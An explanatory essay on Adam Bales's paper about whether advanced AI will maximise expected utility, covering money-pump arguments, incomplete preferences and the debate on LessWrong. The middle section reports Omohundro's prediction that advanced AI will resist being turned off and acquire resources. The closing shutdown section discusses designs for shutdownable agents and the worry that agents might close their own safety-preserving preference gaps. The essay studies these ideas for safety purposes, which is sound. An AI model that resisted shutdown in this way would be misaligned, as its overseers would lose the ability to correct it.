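# Adam Bales's "Will AI Avoid Exploitation?" and the argument that advanced AI will maximise expected utility

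## The argument that advanced AI will maximise expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid its foundations in the 1940s, and it became the basis of modern microeconomics. Since about 2007, some researchers concerned with the risks of AI have used the theory to predict how very capable AI systems will behave. They argue that if an agent's choices do not fit the theory, someone could offer it a series of trades that it would accept one by one but that together guarantee it a loss. Advanced AI is unlikely to accept such a series, they say, because doing so is a kind of incompetence. They conclude that the choices of advanced AI will fit the theory.

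Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, calls this the EU argument and concludes that it fails, though Bales also thinks that a weaker, more careful argument can emerge from the failure. If the EU argument worked, one could use a few general premises to predict something about an AI system's behaviour without knowing whether its builders had used neural networks, theorem provers or some method not yet invented. Bales has in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least roughly comparable to humans in creative, scientific, economic, political and military thinking. Such a prediction would be valuable because it is hard to speculate about these systems with any confidence.

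### Expected utility and the four axioms

Bales introduces the theory with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Weighting each payoff by its chance and adding the results gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3, so the bet has an expected monetary value of £3. Expected utility theory keeps this arithmetic and changes both ingredients. In place of money it uses utilities, numbers for how desirable the agent finds each outcome, because money is not all that matters in a decision. In place of objective chances it uses credences, the agent's own degrees of belief, because agents seldom know the objective chances. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

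EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(s_a), summed over every state s in S

where S is the set of possible states of the world, Cr(s) is the agent's credence in the state s, and U(s_a) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state. Suppose an agent thinks it 80% likely to rain. It gives utility 10 to staying dry with its hands free, 7 to staying dry under an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, and taking it has 7, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the umbrella.

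An AI system might literally maximise expected utility, with a stored table of utilities and a routine that multiplies and adds. Or it might choose as if it did, so that some set of credences and utilities would predict its choices, whatever its internal workings. Bales addresses only the second, weaker claim, on the ground that the difference does not matter for prediction.

Decision theorists use an agent's preferences to say when it chooses in this way. On Bales's behavioural reading, preferring A to B means being disposed to choose A when both are on offer. The options are prospects, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A ≻ B means that the agent strictly prefers A to B, and A ≽ B means that it either strictly prefers A or is indifferent. There are four conditions, or axioms, on these preferences.

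1. **Completeness.** For all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both). The agent can compare any two prospects. Either it prefers one of them or it is indifferent.
2. **Transitivity.** If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. "Taller than" works the same way.
3. **Continuity.** If A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities p and q, each strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C. Here pA + (1−p)C is a prospect that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. An agent that holds B will risk C for a high enough chance of A, and will keep B if C is too likely.
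4. **Independence.** If A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. A preference for A over B survives when the agent might get some third thing instead.

A representation theorem proves that an agent whose preferences satisfy axioms like these behaves as if maximising expected utility. There is some utility function on which the agent weakly prefers A to B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's. The numbers are partly a matter of convention, since doubling every utility or adding a million to each would not change the agent's choices. The theorem gives no reason to think that any actual agent satisfies the axioms, and it implies nothing about which outcomes an agent values or how its internals work. Bales also assumes that AI systems have credences, and admits that this assumption is substantial.

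### Money pumps

We therefore need some further reason to expect AI systems to satisfy the axioms, and the usual one is that violating them leaves an agent worse off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, illustrates this in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a 2015 essay on Arbital, a former website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment. An agent in Berkeley would rather be in San Francisco, and pays $50 for a taxi there. In San Francisco it would rather be in San Jose, and pays another $50. In San Jose it would rather be in Berkeley, and pays $50 more. It has now spent $150 to return to where it began, and may do the same again.

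Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. The agent's preferences here are San Jose ≻ San Francisco ≻ Berkeley ≻ San Jose, which violates transitivity, and no three numbers could be ordered this way. We can judge that the agent has done badly without deciding which city is nicest, as long as it also cares about money or something that money buys. If it had stayed at home, it would have had the same location and $150 more. Yudkowsky calls its behaviour a dominated strategy, because an available alternative is better in one respect that the agent cares about and worse in none.

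Violations of independence lead to a less obvious pump. In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which also appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2019, Yudkowsky works through a version of the Allais paradox, a well-known finding about human choice. People choose between (1A) a certain $1 million and (1B) a 90% chance of $5 million. Most take the certain million. Others choose between (2A) a 50% chance of $1 million and (2B) a 45% chance of $5 million, and most of them take 2B. Each choice looks sensible enough, but no utility function allows both. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring 1A to 1B means that

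u₁ > 0.9u₅ + 0.1u₀.

Halving both sides and adding 0.5u₀ gives

0.5u₁ + 0.5u₀ > 0.45u₅ + 0.55u₀,

which is a preference for 2A over 2B. The second pair of gambles is simply the first pair with a coin flip in front of it.

Suppose an agent has both of the popular preferences and is shown a switch set to A. Someone will soon flip a coin. On heads the agent gets nothing, and on tails it plays 1A or 1B, depending on the switch. Before the flip, it is in effect choosing between 2A and 2B, so it pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, it is choosing between 1A and 1B, so it pays a second penny to move the switch back. If the coin lands heads, it has lost the first penny for no benefit. Either way, it would have done better by leaving the switch at A.

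### From money pumps to predictions about AI

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company Self-Aware Systems worked on self-improving software, used this kind of reasoning to predict how machines will behave. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, argued that self-improvement leads AI systems to converge on the economic agent of von Neumann's theory. In a talk on the paper, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro explained why the older proofs were not enough. Von Neumann and his successors began from a list of things that a rational agent ought to accept, but it is hard to argue that an AI system that developed in some complicated way will obey any such list. A stronger argument shows what the system would lose by disobeying.

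Omohundro measures that loss in physical resources. Everything a system does uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do useful work), and having more of these helps with almost any goal. A "vulnerability" is something that uses up these resources with no benefit by the system's own standards. Circular preferences are one example. Others arise in betting, whether on a roulette wheel, where the probabilities are objective, or on a horse race, where people's estimates differ. An agent with the wrong pattern of preferences or beliefs may accept a set of bets that loses money whatever the outcome. Omohundro's theorem is that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent, meaning it maximises expected utility.

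Humans have many such vulnerabilities, but Omohundro argues that an AI able to inspect and rewrite its own code could look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, and would have an incentive to remove them. Evolution, by contrast, works only on situations that arise. He gives the example of a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, coming back every day for a month. Natural selection would remove this behaviour only if shiny bumpers were common. Similarly, competitors in a market can punish only the weaknesses they have found.

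The forecast came with a qualification. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro says that a system will want to eliminate all its irrationalities if it can do so without giving up too much, and he treats the fully rational agent as the limit of this process. *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007) claims that self-improving systems will try to come as close as possible to that ideal. Self-Aware Systems' *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013) includes the qualification in its title, and adds that designers will have strong reasons to build systems whose choices are consistent for important tasks, such as controlling missile defences.

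Much of the interest in the forecast came from the consequences Omohundro drew from it. An agent that maximises expected utility takes whatever action best serves its goals, and for nearly any goal it helps to stay in operation and to acquire resources. A chess-playing robot can't win games once it is turned off, so on this account it will resist being turned off. Omohundro (2007) calls such tendencies drives in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in February 2008. He expects them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless something explicitly counteracts them. *AI prediction case study 5*, an outside assessment of that paper, separates the claim that a generic AI design could end up with these drives from the claim that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence in the paper for the first claim.

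In his 2015 essay, Yudkowsky credits Omohundro with the original version of the taxi example and describes more ways that incoherent behaviour could disappear. Besides the system modifying itself, programmers who see it paying for circular taxi rides will want to correct it, and a training process that rewards results will tend to favour a system that keeps its $150. Nobody has to value rationality for its own sake, as long as particular losses show up as problems and are easy to remove. Yudkowsky infers that strong and general optimisation will eliminate behaviour that a clearly visible alternative dominates, and that the remaining behaviour will look coherent to human observers.

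The essay published on LessWrong in 2019 explains more fully why coherence should take the form of expected utility rather than some other theory. Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples, and finishes with five apples and one orange. She has thrown away three apples, however many apples an orange is worth to her. This could not have happened if she had traded at a consistent rate. Similarly, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget must act as if each life had a consistent price in dollars, apart from some complications with large, indivisible purchases. Otherwise, spending the same money differently would save more people. In both examples, the need for consistent relative values follows from the desire for more fruit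 or more survivors, without assuming that the agent has a utility function.

Yudkowsky maintains that a large family of theorems leads from different starting points to this same structure, and that no competing theory has comparable support. This is the best available reason for using expected utility as the default model of an unknown agent, but it depends heavily on the theorems, which the essay does not prove. As Yudkowsky says, the essay's demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and for the step to weighting utilities by probabilities the reader must consult the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem.

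The conclusion of the 2015 Arbital essay is more limited than its title might suggest. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence requires more computation than any bounded agent has. For example, such an agent may give a difficult theorem a low probability, then give a higher one to the theorem together with a helpful lemma, because the lemma has brought a proof to mind. This is incoherent, since two statements cannot be more likely to both be true than one of them alone. Yudkowsky claims only that humans will not be able to predict any specific, large violation of coherence. If a violation is simple enough for humans to foresee, the agent has enough computation to find it too, and if it does enough damage for humans to care about, removing it is worth the effort for the agent.

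Even this has exceptions. A predictable violation could persist if it did the agent no harm. Yudkowsky thinks it highly probable that the argument does not apply to at least some designs for a mind, and he allows that there may be an undiscovered alternative better than probability theory and decision theory. A system might also become powerful by applying a lot of computing power to fixed algorithms, without the kind of optimisation that removes incoherence. The practical advice is therefore that no plan for developing AI safely should depend on advanced AI being coherent, unless the plan has some further safeguard.

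### Bales's three premises

Bales condenses this material into an argument with three named premises.

- **Exploitability.** An exploitability argument can justify each of the four axioms, by showing that an agent which violates the axiom would accept a series of trades leading to a guaranteed loss.
- **Avoidance.** AGI will not be exploitable in this way.
- **Informativeness.** Knowing that AGI will behave as if maximising expected utility helps people to make practically useful predictions about what it will do.

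If an AGI violated one of the four axioms, then by Exploitability it would be open to a money pump, but by Avoidance it is not. So it satisfies all four axioms, and by a representation theorem it behaves as if maximising expected utility. Bales includes Informativeness, though it is not strictly part of the proof, because an abstract model of AGI has little point unless it helps people anticipate the AGI's behaviour.

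Bales describes his reconstruction as a natural and straightforward way to make a whole family of arguments precise, but acknowledges in a note that Yudkowsky's views are more nuanced. Avoidance is an unqualified claim about what AGI will be like, whereas Yudkowsky's claim is about what humans will be able to foresee, so an objection could defeat the first without defeating the second. Omohundro's position also differs from the reconstruction, because he expected self-improving systems to write down their goals as explicit utility functions. Bales considers only as-if maximising, so he does not test that prediction.

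The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford issued Bales's paper as a working paper in December 2023, and the journal *Philosophical Studies* published it online the same year as part of a special issue on AI safety. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, now lists it in the journal's 2025 volume (volume 182, issue 7, pages 1519–1538) and gives Bales's current affiliation as Google DeepMind. The posts announcing the paper on forums used by alignment researchers drew hardly any replies. People had by then been debating arguments of this kind for several years. Bales cites forum posts by Rohin Shah (2018), Richard Ngo (2019) and Katja Grace (2021), and one from 2023 by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who claims that there are no theorems of the kind Yudkowsky's argument needs.

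## Can every departure from expected utility be exploited?

The Exploitability premise requires a money pump for each of the four axioms. Drawing on the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Bales concludes that there are exploitability arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence but none for continuity. The premise is therefore false, or at least not yet supported. Alignment researchers have argued mostly about completeness instead, because some of them doubt that its money pump works.

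### Continuity and quasi-exploitation

An agent violates continuity if there is some outcome it will never risk. Suppose it prefers A to B and B to C, but always keeps B rather than accept a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. No ordinary utility function fits this agent. If the three prospects had utilities u(A) > u(B) > u(C), the agent would have to prefer the gamble to B whenever the chance of A exceeded

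(u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)),

and this number is always less than 1.

Bales takes from Gustafsson the nearest thing to a money pump against such an agent. It needs one further assumption: since the agent prefers A to B, there is some slightly worse version of A, written A⁻, that it also prefers to B. We then have A⁻ ≻ B, and also B ≻ pA + (1−p)C for every p strictly between 0 and 1. By transitivity,

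A⁻ ≻ pA + (1−p)C for every such p.

A⁻ is the same as A except that the agent pays a penny. If the agent holds a gamble with a 10% risk of C, it will pay the penny to have A for certain. It will also pay the penny to remove a risk of 1%, 0.1%, or any other risk, however small. An expected utility maximiser that values A at 0, C at −1,000 and the loss of a penny at −0.01 behaves differently. A risk r of C lowers its expected utility by 1,000r, so it pays only when r is greater than 1 in 100,000.

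Bales calls this quasi-exploitation. It looks strange to pay a fixed amount for an ever smaller benefit, but the agent doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss. Unlike the taxi passenger, who paid $150 to return to Berkeley and could have stayed there for free, this agent never had the option of a certain A for free, and the gamble it gave up might have ended in C. A finite machine may not have preferences fine enough for the extra assumption to hold, but Bales replies that this makes no difference, since there is no sure loss even with the assumption.

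A defender of the EU argument could claim that AGI will avoid quasi-exploitation too, but Bales is sceptical. An AGI that promotes wellbeing might assign disvalue to suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It might then give infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, in which case it would accept some fixed loss to avoid any chance of this. It is also unclear whether an adversary could profit from such a system. Someone might promise it infinite value for a single payment of £100, but the person may be lying, and plausibly the system would have a better way to use £100 to promote infinite value.

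Another option is to drop continuity. Mathematicians have had models of agents without it since the 1950s, and some models now drop completeness too. Bales grants that this would make the lack of a money pump for continuity irrelevant, but worries that agents in these models are so unconstrained that we could predict little about them. The remaining option is to keep continuity as a simplifying assumption and use exploitability arguments for the other three axioms. Bales thinks this is worth taking seriously, because a simplified model can still be informative. However, the model would be wrong about any AI that gives one consideration absolute priority over the rest, and some researchers want to build such an AI.

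### Completeness and preferential gaps

An agent with incomplete preferences can't rank all its options, so it departs further from expected utility theory than an agent that violates only continuity, which can still rank them all. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) argues that avoiding losses gives a capable agent no reason to have complete preferences.

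Thornley distinguishes two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer either pot if it gains an eleventh. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap, and completeness rules such gaps out. An agent that has to choose between two options can therefore still violate completeness, because not reliably choosing one of them doesn't show that it is indifferent.

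In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with gaps, which Gustafsson discusses in his book. Suppose an agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but has a gap between the album and each of these options. It can have the egg with the dollar, but it doesn't prefer that to the album, so it may give it up for the chance to choose between the album and the egg alone. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, so it may then choose the egg. It ends up with the egg alone when it could have had the dollar too, even though it knew in advance what the choices would be.

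This pump works only if the agent happens to make both choices, which its preferences permit but don't require. Thornley therefore proposes a policy of never choosing an option that the agent considers strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up A, the agent takes the album and refuses A⁻. It had no preference for A⁻ over the album, so the policy doesn't make it act against its preferences.

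Thornley proves that this holds more generally, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and reasons backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now has to choose between X and Y. It prefers X to Y, but the policy forbids X because X is worse than A. By transitivity, Y is worse than A too. An agent that looked ahead would have seen that both options were worse than A and would have taken A, so it never faces this choice.

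Gustafsson also has a stronger pump, in which the agent's preferences compel its choice at every step. It relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. On this principle, having turned down A earlier can't make it irrational for the agent to choose A⁻ now. Thornley answers that an argument about AI needs a different premise, that advanced systems will in fact ignore what they have turned down, which a system that follows the policy does not do.

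One commenter on the post pointed out that the policy uses memory, which the agent might put to better use. Another described an agent that turns down one gamble for a better one and then gets a poor result. The original policy could stop the agent from trading that result for a slightly worse version of the first gamble, even if the trade would now be an improvement. Thornley agreed and restricted the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime.

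### Why Thornley finds no theorem

An agent with preferential gaps cannot be represented as maximising expected utility. If such an agent can also avoid dominated strategies, there can be no theorem that every agent outside expected utility theory is liable to pursue them. Yet Yudkowsky had appealed to a large family of theorems to support that claim, so Thornley went through the ones that people cite.

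The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Leonard Savage, and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey connect axioms with utility functions, but they don't concern losses. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses from bets, but they constrain only credences, not preferences. Cox's theorem also concerns only degrees of belief. Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky had referred his readers to, comes closest. It concerns policies for choosing actions in response to observations, and it implies that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

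Thornley finds a related mistake in Omohundro's 2007 derivation, where Omohundro overlooks completeness and so assumes that preferences without cycles must be transitive. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C, its preferences contain no cycle but aren't transitive. Thornley adds that Omohundro overlooks continuity.

Gustafsson's book does not fix this. Thornley says it offers money-pump arguments for all four axioms, including the continuity argument that Bales classes as quasi-exploitation. But these arguments make substantive assumptions about how agents choose, and the ones for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. If Thornley is right about completeness, the other three arguments lose their support too. This is a much larger problem for Exploitability than the one Bales identifies.

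### Two objections from the comments

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in the comments on Thornley's post that hardly anyone holds the view it attacks. One can easily imagine an extremely powerful AI that satisfies the axioms except in one tiny respect that never matters. Habryka doubted that the writers Thornley quotes would deny this, and noted that some had explicitly said the relevant situations may not arise.

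Thornley replied that the target was the weaker claim that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. I think this answers the charge of attacking a straw man, because an agent with gaps in its preferences and the right policy avoids such strategies whatever trades it is offered.

Habryka also asked for a realistic example of an intelligent, powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences, but the post contains only schematic examples.

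Yudkowsky first offered to supply the missing theorem. If an agent has no preference between two goods, he wrote, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. But Thornley's policy does give the agent a reason to object. Yudkowsky then compared the argument to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences, and asked what a powerful agent would do that was incoherent but not dominated. Thornley answered that a rock counts as indifferent between all options, so its preferences are complete, and he again described the agent with A, A⁻ and B.

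That answer lists preferences, whereas Yudkowsky had asked for behaviour, but the behaviour is easy to describe. Suppose many copies of the agent each make a single choice. Between A (the egg with the dollar) and B (the album), some copies take A and others take B. Copies choosing between A⁻ and B also divide, but those choosing between A and A⁻ all take A. If we treat divided choices as indifference, then u(A) = u(B) and u(B) = u(A⁻), so the copies should also be indifferent between A and A⁻, which they are not. Yet no copy has taken an option worse than the one it turned down, and in Chang's pump the policy prevents any copy from ending up with A⁻.

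Yudkowsky also remarked that an agent is dominated if it passes up free money, as well as if someone pumps money out of it. This is a fair test that some policies fail. Suppose the agent can keep A, or give it up for a choice between B and A⁺, an improved version of A. An agent that only trades for something it strictly prefers will refuse to swap A for B, and so never gets the chance to take A⁺. Thornley points out this flaw in an earlier proposal by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. But Thornley's own policy, as worded, covers only options the agent has already turned down, so it doesn't by itself stop the agent from keeping A either.

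Thornley conceded that there may be some reason to expect advanced AI to have transitive preferences after all. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C, might choose C over A, pay a penny to trade C for B, and pay another to trade B for A, which it could have had for nothing. An agent that foresaw these offers would take A at once, but Thornley had come to doubt that we should assume such foresight when predicting how advanced AI will behave.

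### Would an agent fill its own gaps?

Even if nobody can exploit an agent with gaps in its preferences, the agent might do better without them. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue this with an example of two people who must agree on a pizza. Their utilities are as follows.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
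| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

The pair receives a few random offers to replace its current pizza, and either person can veto a trade. The pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom, but has no preference between anchovy and either of the other two toppings. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. So the pair can get stuck with mushroom even though both would rather have pepperoni.

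Before the offers begin, John could promise not to veto the move from mushroom to anchovy, and David could promise not to veto the move from anchovy to pepperoni. One of them might lose from this if one kind of offer is more common than the other. To prevent that, they can make each promise binding only with some probability, chosen so that the overall chance of anchovy stays the same. The promises then only shift probability from mushroom to pepperoni, and a shift of 10 percentage points raises each one's expected utility by 0.1. Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any agent that prefers one state to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. Such an agent has an incentive to commit itself to more complete preferences, and they conclude that only utility maximisers are stable.

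They list several weaknesses in their own argument. The pair thinks ahead when it signs the contract but not when it trades, and both people must have the same beliefs about which offers are likely. Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, denies the conclusion. Petersen's agent compares whole plans rather than single trades. Among the plans that are acceptable at the time, it picks any that was not strictly dominated by another of those plans at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule and reasoning backwards never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The agent's preferences need not be complete, or even transitive, as long as no cycle includes a strict preference.

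This covers the case that Thornley's policy misses, because keeping A is a worse plan than going on to take A⁺. It also suggests a different explanation of the pizza example, which is that the pair loses out because it judges each trade separately. If it compared whole plans and could randomise, it could make the same trades as under the contract without first settling whether it prefers anchovy to mushroom.

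Wentworth was not persuaded that this keeps the preferences incomplete in any useful sense. In a comment on Petersen's post, he objected that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences favouring that plan, so the completion happens all at once. Petersen replied by distinguishing what an agent chooses from what it would have been willing to choose. If a mule that cannot compare hay with water sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it was equally willing to go to the water. Petersen also has formal results for agents that discover new choices along the way. If the new choices lead to no new outcomes, the gaps in the agent's preferences have no tendency to close. If they do lead to new outcomes, there is a permanent limit on how far the gaps can close.

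Petersen's theorem refutes the claim that avoiding dominated strategies implies utility maximisation. Wentworth's objection still has some force if the aim is to predict one agent in one known situation, because the agent's choices there may exactly match some utility function. But we could not use that function to predict what another copy of the agent would do in the same situation.

### Where Bales and Thornley differ

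The same issue separates Bales from Thornley. In a note, Bales says that Thornley asks whether AGI will actually decide by maximising expected utility, whereas Bales wants only to model its behaviour. For that purpose, Bales suspects the exploitability argument for completeness succeeds, but doesn't develop the point. Bales adds that if the argument fails, some combination of the three repairs might still work, with modifications.

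This is not a general objection to incomplete preferences. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield observe that such preferences are ubiquitous in ordinary life, and argue for revising decision theory to make it useful to people who have them.

A comment by Charlie Steiner on Thornley's post suggests a defence of the suspicion. From the outside, an agent that remembers what it has turned down looks as if it values the options it first chose between equally. If it runs for long enough, it will look as if its preferences are complete. Thornley accepted that a wide enough variety of past decisions would have this effect, but said this might take a very long time or never happen. Thornley also denied that gaps in an agent's preferences are visible only from the inside. Once we settle what the preferences are about, which is itself in dispute, we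 can find the gaps by watching what the agent chooses, as with the divided choices between egg and album. Bales's focus on behaviour therefore doesn't settle the matter, and the case for completeness remains a suspicion.

### Shutdown

The dispute matters in practice because some proposals for making AI accept being switched off depend on violating these axioms. Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of equal length. Such an agent would have a preference gap between early and late shutdown, and so no reason to spend resources on changing the timing. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon's *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead proposes violating continuity, by giving an instruction to shut down absolute priority over every other task.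 Wentworth and Lorell regard their argument as bad news for designs like Thornley's, since a capable agent would have an incentive to close the gaps that keep it safe. If Petersen is right, the agent can keep those gaps without accepting a sure loss.

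## Would development remove exploitable preferences?

Even if there were a money pump for every axiom, the EU argument would still need Avoidance, the premise that AGI will not be open to money pumps. The case for this premise rests on what Bales calls optimisation power, the work and resources that go into making a system capable. Developers will put a great deal of work into AGI, keeping and improving the most capable systems and dropping the others. The systems that do well will attract money. AI will probably help too, perhaps by generating training data or discovering better training algorithms. All this should make systems more competent, and it seems incompetent for an agent to pay $150 for taxi rides that take it back to where it started.

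Bales grants that more optimisation will plausibly make a system less exploitable. But Avoidance rules out exploitability altogether, and Bales thinks the drawbacks of full immunity would probably outweigh its benefits.

### Successful but inconsistent

Company boards face harsh commercial competition, yet many decide by majority vote. Bales imagines a board of three people who rank options X, Y and Z as follows:

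| Director | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

The board's preferences are intransitive even though each director's are transitive. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If the board starts with X, a majority will pay to swap it for Z, a different majority will pay to swap Z for Y, and a third will pay to get X back. Democracies can do something similar over time, because preferences change with the government, and those of three successive governments may form the same kind of cycle. Bales infers that either such losses are small in practice or the benefits of voting outweigh them.

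This is fair evidence that an organisation can thrive with circular preferences. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a board votes to share power among people who disagree, and an AI developer may have no such reason to build disagreement into a system. Directors also remember earlier votes and would probably refuse to buy X a second time.

Bales also suggests that more intelligent agents may be less consistent. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has discussed the finding that humans violate the axioms, while many other animals come close to satisfying them. A more intelligent agent notices more distinctions and has preferences about them, so its preferences can be inconsistent in more ways. For example, an agent that distinguishes 10 outcomes has 120 sets of three outcomes in which its preferences could form a cycle, and one that distinguishes 100 has 161,700. Bales does not regard either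 consideration as decisive.

### What immunity is worth

An agent gains nothing from being immune to exploitation that never happens. To money-pump an AGI, someone would have to know its preferences, want to exploit them, and have the means to do so. If the AGI has circular preferences about some rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can profit. An unlucky run of events could also lead an agent through the same losing series of choices without an exploiter, but Bales replies that this justifies immunity only to the kinds of loss likely to arise naturally.

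An AI's preferences may be easier to learn than a person's. Anyone with access to a language model can ask it the same question thousands of times, and may be able to practise on one copy before dealing with another. Bales suggests in a note that an adversary with an AGI's source code might be able to exploit it in ways that humans cannot exploit each other.

Bales also argues that people don't usually exploit each other through money pumps. Exploitative employers rely on economic power or threats, fraudsters on false information, and investors on a better understanding of the market. Satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against any of these, so an adversary who finds that an AGI has no circular preferences can try another method. This makes immunity to money pumps less valuable, but Bales acknowledges that it still has some value, because some would-be exploiters will have no other method.

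### What immunity costs

Instead of making a system's preferences consistent, developers could work on something else, such as teaching it to reason about financial markets, which might protect it from more losses. With enough optimisation they could do both, though Bales doubts that they will ever have that much available.

Maximising expected utility also takes computation, and a system that describes the world in fine detail cannot feasibly calculate the expected utility of every option. Some researchers argue that it cannot even act as if it had, because reliably making the right choices would amount to solving the same intractable problem. Bales thinks this claim is too strong. A system can use a coarser description of the world, which misses some of its complexity, or it can approximate the right choices. Both approaches still use up resources.

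The remaining drawback arises when an AGI designs its own successor. Suppose the AGI has the circular preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. To give its successor transitive preferences, it has to drop one of these. Suppose it replaces C ≻ A with A ≻ C. The successor will then pay to replace C with A, which the AGI considers a change for the worse because it still prefers C to A.

This drawback looks smaller compared with the alternative. Suppose each swap costs a penny. A successor that ranks A above B and B above C might pay a penny to replace C with A, and would then stop. A successor that shares its maker's preferences will pay to replace C with B, B with A, and A with C, and may then go round again. The maker has good reason to pass on the cycle only if it doesn't expect anyone to offer all three swaps. Petersen's rule for choosing between whole plans doesn't help here, because it doesn't cover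 cycles of strict preferences. Human developers have no reason of this kind to preserve a cycle they don't share.

Bales doesn't quantify the drawbacks or the benefits of full immunity to exploitation, so the conclusion that the drawbacks are greater is a judgement. The conclusion also applies only to full immunity, and developers can instead remove just the inconsistencies that cause losses. Bales allows for this in the revised premise that AGI will be pushed towards approximating an agent immune to exploitation, especially in situations it is likely to meet, and even more so where exploitation is a serious risk.

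### How much disagreement with Yudkowsky remains

Yudkowsky made a similar claim in a 2015 essay, where he predicted only that humans would be unable to foresee large violations of coherence. Bales cites that essay to support the idea that AGI might behave as if it were maximising expected utility in most of its dealings with humans. Both expect development to remove the damaging and obvious inconsistencies first.

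Bales and Yudkowsky differ on how far this push goes and what we should assume in the meantime. Bales says it need not bring AGI particularly close to maximising expected utility. In his Arbital essay, Yudkowsky adds what he calls a final implicit step, which is that if we can't predict any specific violation, we should reason about the agent as if it were coherent. This doesn't follow automatically, because a programmer can be confident that a large program contains bugs without knowing where any of them are.

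One reader of Bales's paper defended something like this step in a LessWrong comment. The reader argued that an observer who can't exploit an AI may find it useful to model the AI as a maximiser, however complicated and flawed the AI really is. Similarly, a poor chess player may have no better way to predict an above-average player than to expect high-scoring moves. The reader also noted a weakness in this defence. Whether someone has exploited an agent depends on how we score outcomes, so we would need to explain how we know the AI is unexploitable by that score. The rules of chess define winning, but we may not know what an AI is trying to achieve.

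Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that the AI has been through strong and general optimisation. He gave a 75% probability that this will be true of any agent powerful enough to matter for humanity's survival. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* offers two reasons. The practical ways of producing such agents tend to involve this kind of optimisation, and the agents would go on to optimise themselves. So a system that owes its power to known algorithms and a lot of computing power would be an exception only if someone also stopped it from modifying itself or creating other agents.

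A participant in a later discussion would have put the figure above 95% if the claim meant only that nobody will create a powerful agent by chance, but found the term "optimised" unclear because known algorithms are often highly optimised already. The ambiguity matters for language models, because developers train them using well-known methods and enormous computing power.

In a 2019 forum post that Bales cites, the computer engineer Wei Dai listed three ways Yudkowsky's claim could be false. One is that the AI encounters situations unlike those in its training. No developer can train a system on everything it might face, so its behaviour may be coherent only in familiar circumstances. Dai adds that training on a wide enough range of situations might produce an agent that explicitly maximises expected utility everywhere, though its goals outside that range could be very hard to predict.

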